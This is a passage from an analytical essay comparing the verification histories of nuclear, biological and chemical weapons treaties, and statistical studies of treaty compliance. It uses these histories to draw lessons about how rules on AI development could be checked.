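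In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes what followed. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The American under secretary for arms control wanted a new agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and dealt with China's growing stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador said China would not join such talks at this stage. Gottemoeller warned that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might be able to add them faster.

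Trump, Putin and Xi held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December no negotiations on limits had begun, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). American and Russian limits on long-range weapons have gone from agreements verified by satellite, to treaties with on-site inspections, to an informal, conditional Russian promise. This promise is weaker than the 1972 agreements, which bound both governments and protected the satellites used to verify compliance.

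### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban talks included a dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley points out that these numbers were political, but a rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered.

In 1958 the Americans estimated that sensors would pick up 100 unexplained tremors a year on Soviet territory, though better data had lowered the figure by 1963. Suppose there were 100, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random and always recognised the site of a nuclear test. If one tremor was a test, seven inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it and three would have a 3 per cent chance, neither of which is much of a deterrent. If ten were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 53 per cent with seven inspections and 27 per cent with three. The real chances would be better, because inspectors would pick the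 most suspicious tremors. The Americans therefore had some reason to hold out for seven if they were worried about a long series of tests, but much less if they were worried about one or two.

The governments avoided the problem that August by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and underground testing continued for almost three decades. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each state could monitor with its own instruments. The governments fitted the rule to the limits of existing sensors instead of agreeing the rule first.

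Nobody has established a clear violation of the 1963 treaty. The most serious suspicion dates from September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that resembled a nuclear explosion. The evidence that it was a nuclear test is still mixed, and experts disagree about who would have carried it out.

### A limit that was hard to measure

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it until 1990, but in 1976 both said they would observe it. Each had to judge the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded far away.

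Those judgements could be badly wrong. The magnitude of a seismic signal rises by roughly 0.8 for every tenfold increase in an explosion's power. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, where American scientists had learned to match signals to explosions. An analyst who failed to correct for a difference of 0.3 in magnitude would mistake a Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of about 350. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit several times. Many seismologists thought it had not, and Baker finds no clear violation.

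So for years weak verification here mainly caused unjustified suspicion. False confidence was much less of a problem, at least in Washington. The joint measurements of 1988 remedied this by giving the Americans a few Soviet explosions of known size, which they could use to correct their estimates of the others.

The treaty's new verification protocol followed in June 1990. It allowed each side to place instruments in the ground near the other's larger tests and to bring in its own seismic equipment. The protocol took effect that December, about seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test in October, so the strong checks came too late to apply to any Soviet test.

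### The three records compared

In the table, checks count as strong once inspectors could go on site to look for the serious breaches most likely to occur. A different cut-off would change the number of years, but probably not enough to alter the overall pattern.

| | First rule | First checks | Years to strong checks | What brought the improvement | What went undetected meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
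| **Safeguards** | Peaceful-use conditions on nuclear exports in the 1950s, then the NPT, in force from 1970 | Visits to single facilities from 1959, then to all self-reported sites from the early 1970s | 27 (1970 to 1997) | The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, and soon afterwards the dispute with North Korea | Iraq's weapons programme, and secret work in several other countries |
| **US-Soviet limits** | SALT I and the missile-defence treaty, 1972 | Satellites and other national technical means | 15 to the INF Treaty (1987), 22 to START I in force (1994) | A political thaw under Gorbachev | No known large breach, but satellites could not count warheads inside missiles or missiles in storage |
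| **Test bans** | The 1963 ban on tests above ground and under water, then the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 | Each state's own sensors | 27 from the first treaty, 16 from the second (both to 1990) | The same thaw, and joint measurements in 1988 | No clear breach, one suspected test in 1979, and long uncertainty about the size of Soviet tests |

While nuclear verification was improving, some gaps did much more damage than others. Safeguards missed whole weapons programmes, while the satellites and seismometers of the 1970s have no comparable failure on record. Silos and explosions are hard to hide, and negotiators had limited both rules to what their instruments could detect. Under the NPT, by contrast, states promised far more than inspectors were checking.

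### How much a clean record proves

Baker concludes that the strongest verification systems for nuclear safeguards, missiles and nuclear tests each grew out of a weaker one, and that none has had a known major failure. These systems are comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the worldwide sensor network that the Group of Scientific Experts designed. The weaker systems that preceded them missed several serious breaches, nearly all of them in safeguards.

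This is encouraging, but few countries have tested the strong systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a suspected weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors took samples at three sites there and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, but it is unclear how long after the activity they did so. Nobody seriously alleges that either side tried to keep far more long-range missiles than the treaties allowed, so inspectors never had to find a large hidden force.

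The sensor network has the best record, having detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. On their own, six detections in six tests would still be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Stronger evidence comes from decades of earthquakes and older explosions, which show how small a signal the network can detect.

Counting known failures also leaves out any that remain secret. In 1990 the old safeguards had a nearly clean record too, and Hogg had no obvious reason to doubt them. Baker offers two reasons to think that few such secrets remain today. Countries that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, since the weapons are meant to deter, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors hid. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply better to finished bombs than to programmes a government quietly dropped.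 Countries with something to hide may also decline the Additional Protocol, which would keep its record clean even if it never led to the detection of a secret programme.

### Failures, thaws and reversals

All of these agreements had some means of verification from the start. The NPT had existing inspectors, SALT I had satellites, and the test bans had seismometers and airborne sampling. The closest to an exception is the 2002 treaty between George W. Bush and Putin, which had no checks of its own, but the two countries could still use START I's inspections until START I expired in 2009. The nuclear record therefore supports starting with rudimentary verification, but offers little evidence for starting with none.

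Nuclear checks improved because of political events, not simply because time passed. The Soviet Union did not agree to admit inspectors to its missile bases during fifteen years of satellite monitoring, but a new leader agreed within a few years of taking office. Safeguards had barely changed for two decades when Iraq's programme was discovered, which happened only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If Saddam Hussein had delayed the invasion, he might have had a bomb before anybody strengthened the inspections. Those who advocate adopting rules before verification can't control when political relations will improve, and can hardly hope for a failure like the one in Iraq.

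The early rules did make it easier to use these openings. In 1991 the IAEA already had staff, laboratories and agreements with most of the world to build on. The 150-kiloton limit gave American and Soviet scientists a specific threshold to measure against. Without the early rules, both reforms would very likely have taken longer.

Governments can lose these gains much faster than they made them. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted unusually extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran then gradually broke the agreement's limits and restricted the inspectors. It has not let them into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors have also never seen another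 plant, at Isfahan, that Iran reported to the agency in 2025 (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). As with New START, the inspection methods still worked, but political relations broke down.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. Baute recalls that in their absence people took the most pessimistic guesses at face value. When the inspectors returned, they made 247 visits to 147 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government used to having no information may not believe good information when it gets it.

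The long waits were survivable partly because nuclear weapons take a long time to build. Baker finds that every weapons programme the older safeguards missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. But AI developers release new models every few months. If verification of an AI rule took even 15 years to become strong, as it did for missiles, a developer that cheated at the start could train, copy and replace dozens of models before inspectors could catch it.

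## Biological and chemical weapons, one ban without verification and one with it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better guide than nuclear treaties to what happens when a rule has no checks. It bans a whole class of weapons and has never had inspectors, while nuclear treaties nearly always came with some checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a related class, and its inspectors planned 200 visits to industrial sites in 2025. Both conventions deal with dual-use technology, which has peaceful as well as harmful uses. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, and a chemical plant can make pesticide or the ingredients of a nerve agent.

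The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but it let countries make and store them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised little more than not to use the weapons first. Italy and Iraq had both joined the protocol, but Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s. Verification was hardly the problem, because gas attacks leave victims. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians from 1984 onwards, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for them.

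### Why the biological ban had no inspectors

In the late 1960s, talks on banning the weapons themselves were stuck, largely over how to verify a chemical ban. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. Its draft treaty banned research for weapons purposes and provided for investigations of suspected breaches. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording and dropped both provisions. Under the treaty, a member that suspected cheating could consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

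The United States could accept a ban on biological weapons without verification because it had already given them up. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before governments signed the treaty, and the military destroyed most of its stocks in 1971 and 1972. His advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and expected nuclear weapons to deter anyone from using them. The United States in effect assumed that a country that cheated would gain little. The Soviet Union had always resisted inspections and had no reason to ask for them here.

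### A programme that grew after signature

The Soviet Union had biological weapons before 1972 and greatly expanded its work on them afterwards. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid research on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. By the late 1980s, tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 treaty, the only time a superpower has admitted to wholesale violation of a post-war arms control treaty.

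American deception may have contributed to the Soviet programme. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to a congressional committee, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971 and stopped it that year. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their view that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. The United States had disarmed, but it had no inspection system to prove it.

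In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at a military facility in the southwest of the city. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that at least 66 people had died and that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. This settled the question fifteen years after the outbreak, though inspectors might have answered it in weeks if Moscow had let them in.

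Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, so it was not a full member in 1990, when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. UN inspectors later worked out that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and a month later, after a senior official defected, that it had put them into weapons.

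Tucker estimates in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the number of countries holding or seeking biological weapons rose from five when the treaty took effect in 1975 to about a dozen in the early 2000s. Most such estimates came from intelligence agencies, which were wrong about Iraq in 2003, so the figure is uncertain. Even if it is much too high, the treaty did not stop the spread of these programmes.

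### Whether the treaty misled governments

None of this shows that any government disarmed or neglected its defences because it trusted the treaty. Nixon made the American decision to disarm before the treaty existed, and in private he dismissed the treaty as meaningless. The US military did let its biological defences run down in the 1970s, but it was neglecting chemical defence as well. In 1973 the army announced plans to abolish its Chemical Corps, when no treaty stopped the Soviet Union from stockpiling nerve gas.

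Britain comes much closer. In July 1979 Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told Parliament that the microbiological research centre at Porton had closed as a defence establishment that April, "following an assessment of requirements in the light of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention" (Hansard (1979)). So a government cited an unverified treaty when explaining why it had cut a precaution. The closure came in the same month as the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The MP whose question Pym was answering had argued that the Soviet capability was greater than any Nazi Germany had possessed.

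The treaty was probably only part of the reason for the closure. The review behind it began as a search for defence savings, and by November 1976 it had concluded that about ten scientists and their supporting staff could meet future military needs (Hansard, 1976). Ministers were also cutting research on defence against chemical weapons and closing an outlying chemical site (Hansard, *Chemical Research Establishment*, 1978). Without the convention, Britain would very likely still have cut biological defence, though perhaps less deeply.

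The words "in the light of" are also ambiguous. Officials may have trusted the Soviet Union to comply, or they may have thought an attack unlikely for other reasons and found the treaty a convenient justification. If the assessment discussed Soviet intentions, it would show which. The lapse was fairly short and easy to reverse. The civilian public health service took over the laboratories, so the expertise was not lost, and by spring 1980 the Ministry of Defence was planning to take over facilities at Porton for new research on biological warfare, according to the State Research Bulletin (1980).

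Western intelligence agencies don't seem to have taken Soviet compliance for granted. In a Cold War assessment, the CIA warned that the Soviet programme was organised so that it could limit itself to research that looked defensive and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of a decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet, stated that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. But the agencies didn't learn the size of Biopreparat until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They might have learned it sooner if they had put more people on the problem in the 1970s. It is unclear whether they moved analysts away because of the treaty or because interest in germ weapons had faded.

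Before the Gulf War, American and British commanders vaccinated many of their troops against anthrax, so they were not relying on Iraq's signature.

There is some evidence that the convention created false confidence, but not much. It consists mainly of one country's cuts to a small research programme, which that country had other reasons to make. The convention did more damage by leaving suspicions unresolved. American officials accused the Soviet Union for a decade without convincing everyone, and Soviet officials continued to suspect the United States of running a programme it had ended.

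### The attempt to add checks

In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected biological weapons sites in exchange for similar visits by its own experts. The American and British experts saw some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement soon lapsed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and think Russia may still keep parts of an offensive programme.

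Meanwhile, the convention's members tried to draft verification rules that would apply to all of them. A group of experts known as VEREX studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and found that none would be enough alone, but that combinations could strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention, began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of more than 200 pages.

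Tucker describes three main elements. Countries would report their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would pay routine visits to some of those sites, and any member could ask for a short-notice investigation of a suspect site or an unusual outbreak. The negotiators wanted to make cheating more awkward by showing what a site was capable of, whatever it was doing that day. They did not expect these measures to catch every violation.

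On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft, "even with changes". His speech is in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). His main argument was that countries would report an almost random selection of potentially relevant sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. The United States alone had thousands of such sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. Most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat, because most biological work goes on there.

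Suppose, for example, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, reports 200 of them and receives 50 visits a year. A weapons laboratory placed at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of a visit in any year. A country trying to hide the laboratory would instead choose a site that nobody had to report.

Rosenberg had answered this objection in *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the speech. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who reasoned that a government would prefer to hide its weapons work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to report the plant and might have to receive inspectors there, it would move the work to a secret site. That would be more expensive, and any evidence of activity there would be suspicious in itself. So visits could make cheating harder even if inspectors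 never found anything.

MacEachin's argument is a good reply to the claim that the protocol would have no effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. The Soviet Union hid weapons work inside civilian institutes for years. The argument also depends on intelligence agencies watching for the secret sites, so a country without good intelligence would gain less from the protocol than the United States would.

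Mahley also feared that inspectors would learn secrets about American biological defence and let competitors infer how companies made their products. Rosenberg pointed out that Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that the risk to companies should be manageable. The United States had already accepted more intrusive chemical inspections, which covered some of the same factories. Other countries had reported on 12 trial visits during the negotiations, and all 12 reports concluded that visits could increase confidence in compliance while protecting confidential information. Most of the governments that ran these trials wanted the protocol, and the United States submitted no reports of its own.

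The worry about biological defence was more serious. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet-style germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts, to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive, but inspectors would have struggled to distinguish it from preparations for an attack. That gave Washington a reason to fear inspections and others a reason to want them.

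A final objection was that some developing countries wanted the protocol to end the export controls that Western governments use to keep dangerous equipment from suspected weapons programmes. Rosenberg answered that the draft contained only guidelines on exports and left the decisions entirely to each country.

Her sharpest criticism was that American negotiators had insisted on many of the weaknesses the US government now complained about. They had limited which defence laboratories countries must report, opposed reporting most production plants, and ruled out taking samples on routine visits. She says nearly all the other Western countries wanted stronger measures. But Mahley claimed even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information. If he was right, a stronger draft would also have failed, while imposing a greater burden.

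Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said that no other country opposed the protocol at that session. This may overstate the other countries' support. Rosenberg lists China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan as having significant objections, and once the United States had refused, they did not have to say whether they would have signed. Boyd (2002), in *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference*, reports that the American decision to reject the draft also had some independent support from experts in the drug and biotechnology industries and at the Stimson Center, though they called Washington's alternatives "tepid".

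At the end of 2001, John Bolton, who thought the draft would give false confidence, demanded an end to the negotiations. The members suspended their conference for a year to keep it from collapsing. When they resumed in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings on national laws, disease surveillance and codes of conduct, but left verification off the agenda (Meier, *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*).

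Verification is again being discussed, as one of seven subjects before a working group that must report to a conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session the group had five negotiating days left. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed over export controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). In 2001 Mahley had promised "new and innovative paradigms" in place of the protocol, whose weak checks Washington turned down, but the convention has since gained neither those checks nor better ones.

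### How the chemical ban got its inspectors

The biological convention also committed its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, but agreement took another 21 years. Governments insisted on verification because armies still took these weapons seriously and the superpowers had huge stocks of them. During the negotiations, Iraq used gas on a large scale, and in 1987 the United States resumed making chemical weapons after an 18-year pause. An early ban without inspectors might have prevented the American production, but it is unlikely to have restrained Iraq, which was already openly violating the Geneva Protocol.

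In 1984 George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, presented an American draft treaty that would have allowed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union objected at first but accepted the principle in 1987, a few months before it agreed to inspections of its missile bases. American officials then began to worry about their own secrets, and the final text lets a host country shield equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

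From the late 1980s, the United States and many other countries held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and some also practised at military bases. Negotiators could see from these trials which records an inspector needed, how long a visit took and what a company could safely keep from view. Chemical companies joined in the planning. This was close to building the tools alongside the rule, although the tools were mostly procedures and trained people rather than new devices.

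Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Members had to report their weapons and the factories that had made them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students, gives the total reported stocks as 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The delay was mainly because burning or neutralising nerve agent near people's homes is slow, expensive and unpopular.

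Inspectors visit civilian industry much less often. Of the 200 visits planned for 2025, 130 were to ordinary chemical plants that do not handle the most sensitive substances. Roughly 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once in 30 years. Mahley contrasted his "twice-removed" randomness with a chemical system that visited every relevant site regularly. That contrast is fair for plants that make close precursors of chemical weapons, but not for the rest of the industry.

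The convention relies on challenge inspections to find hidden weapons. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No country has requested one in nearly 30 years. Members have repeatedly told the organisation to stay ready, and OPCW (2025) reports on its preparations. A government that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The longer the power goes unused, the harder it becomes to use, because a request now would look like an extraordinary accusation.

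### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It reported about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. By mid-2014 ships had taken the chemicals out of the country, which was still at war, and the OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of everything Syria reported.

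Syria had not reported everything. In 2020 the OPCW blamed government forces for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the reported stock had left the country (al-bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). A few days after those attacks, sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun.

The inspectors began raising problems with Syria's self-report in 2014 and eventually listed 26, of which Syria has resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria amended its account 20 times (SNHR, a Syrian human rights group), but the OPCW refused each time to accept it as complete.

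Some politicians were less careful. The deal had removed all the chemicals that Syria had reported, but in July 2014 John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said it had got all of Syria's chemical weapons out. Douglas Hogg had made a similar mistake about Iraq's clean report in 1990. So verification can also lead to false confidence when officials pass on inspectors' findings without the qualifications. But anyone could correct Kerry's claim from the OPCW's monthly reports, while no comparable body could report on Sverdlovsk.

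After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new government invited OPCW inspectors back and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 unreported sites were involved in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had listed. In May 2026 its team found dozens of bombs and rockets at several of them. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed the organisation's assessment since 2014 that the old government had withheld information and tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead it (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities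 for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a fully accurate account of the country's chemical weapons. Israeli air strikes have destroyed some of the evidence, and 75 unreported cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them.

For twelve years, the inspectors knew that Syria's account was false but could not find what was missing. They could probably have done more with a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one after a chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing three sites. OPCW inspectors had visited one of those sites, a research centre at Barzah, twice during 2017 and seen nothing that broke the rules.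 Either the bombers hit the wrong building or the inspectors had missed something. A challenge inspection might have shown which, though it would also have given Syria time to move whatever was there.

Enforcement was weaker than detection. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017. American air strikes that year and the next did not end the attacks. The convention's members waited until April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The OPCW's council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to a Syrian state news agency report, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

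Russia's record is a further warning. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

### Who signs when inspectors come too

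A ban with inspectors seems to make a signature more informative. Of the six countries Bolton named in his 2001 speech, four belonged to the biological weapons ban, but only Iran and Sudan had joined the chemical one. North Korea, which probably has a large stock of chemical weapons, joined the biological ban in 1987 but has never joined the chemical one. Libya joined the biological ban in 1982 and the chemical one only in 2004, after deciding to give up its weapons.

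Six countries are a small sample, and some Arab governments refused to join the chemical convention in protest at Israel's nuclear weapons. Even so, the pattern is consistent with inspections discouraging countries that meant to cheat from joining. Other governments then know which countries to watch, but the countries of most concern stay outside the rule, as Syria did until the United States threatened to attack it.

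The biological protocol also suggests that checks are harder to add later than to include at the start. Countries had to accept inspectors to join the chemical convention, and those that stayed out lost access to some of the chemical trade. This gave American companies a reason to lobby for ratification. Members of the biological convention already had whatever benefits it offered, so inspections would bring them new burdens, and the negotiating rules let any one member block the protocol. An AI agreement that left inspections for later could face the same problem.

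### Other reasons the two bans differ

The chemical convention has clearly done better, but verification is not the only reason. By the time it took effect, both superpowers wanted to get rid of much of their stock. In 1985, eight years before the treaty existed, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the old American weapons. Inspections let each side see that the other was destroying its weapons too, and probably kept the work going when it became expensive, but much of the 72,304 tonnes would have been destroyed anyway.

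Chemical weapons are also easier to find than biological ones. An army needs them by the ton, and relatively few plants make the key ingredients, while even a small quantity of germs can be militarily significant. The negotiators of the 1972 biological weapons ban may have left out inspections partly because they could not see how inspections would work. If so, the difficulty of checking explains both why the ban had no verification and why it failed to stop the Soviet programme, and adding inspectors would have changed less than the comparison between the two treaties suggests.

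Timing also explains part of the difference. In 1972 no Soviet leader would have admitted foreign inspectors to a weapons laboratory, so the alternative to an unverified ban was no ban. The chemical negotiators finished just after the Cold War, when Moscow was accepting inspections of almost everything. But the negotiators of the biological protocol had much the same advantage through the late 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were still fairly good, and they had the chemical convention as a model. They failed because the United States, which had led the push for chemical inspections, decided that biological inspections were not worth having.

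## What statistical studies of treaties show

Comparing the chemical and biological weapons bans can't show how much inspectors contributed, because too much else differed between them. Some researchers therefore compare dozens of treaties, or more than a hundred countries over many years, and use statistics to separate a treaty's effect from other influences. Their results are discouraging about treaties in general, but they are weaker evidence about verification than the headlines suggest, in large part because countries choose which treaties to sign.

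### Easy music

International lawyers have long observed that states mostly keep their agreements. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that the threat of punishment was not a major reason. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical help and more openness. If they were right, AI rules could work without much enforcement.

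Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted the explanation. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise achieve high compliance by choosing treaties that require little of them.

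Suppose a treaty allows each country ten missile tests a year. Of 100 countries, 60 would hold five tests a year anyway and 40 would hold 20. If 55 of the first group and 5 of the second sign, and no country changes its behaviour, 92 per cent of the signatories comply. The treaty has prevented no tests, but the signatories average about 6 a year and the other countries about 18, so a simple comparison suggests that it cut testing by two-thirds.

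If the treaty instead persuades the five heavy testers who signed to limit themselves to ten tests a year, it prevents 50 tests annually. But the compliance rate rises only from 92 to 100 per cent, and the gap between the two averages grows only from about 12 tests to 13, so neither figure is much use for distinguishing a treaty that works from one that does nothing.

Downs and colleagues therefore ask about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it. By this standard SALT I was shallow, because it froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. SALT II, its successor, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

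They are also unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example of people who want rules first. Most of the cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified it. They cite two economists who thought the protocol recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. This criticism fits the original 50 per cent cut better than the complete phase-out that governments agreed in 1990. Companies may also have cut early because they expected the protocol.

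Deeper treaties tempt countries more strongly to cheat, so they need heavier punishment to hold. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even with permanent retaliation, the deepest treaty that holds cuts tariffs by only about 37 per cent.

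Their main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which set ambitious limits on warships that its members repeatedly broke. Two American aircraft carriers each exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was a fifth heavier than Japan had announced. One historian they cite found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

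The INF Treaty and START I are difficult cases for this argument, because both required deep cuts and neither set penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the country's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is fair, but a sceptic could say something similar about almost any treaty that worked, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

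If AI companies keep a promise to publish their safety policies, that is weak evidence that they would keep a promise to delay a valuable model for six months.

### Fifty-three treaties at once

The broadest study, led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier at York University in Toronto, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

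Some of the studies concerned child labour and others trade flows, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). But on this scale, a large study of a small effect can score as high as a small study of a large effect.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The title is stronger than these findings, since Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may have had too little rigorous study.

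The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Oversight and transparency alone made no detectable difference. Fred Iklé, who asked what happens after a violation is detected, would have predicted this.

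However, this finding is based on very few treaties. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 did, including all the security, human rights, humanitarian and maritime treaties. The case for enforcement outside trade therefore rests on two environmental treaties. It may well be right, but the team had no arms control treaty with enforcement provisions to compare with the rest. Enforcement also did not seem to matter for trade treaties, which worked with or without it.

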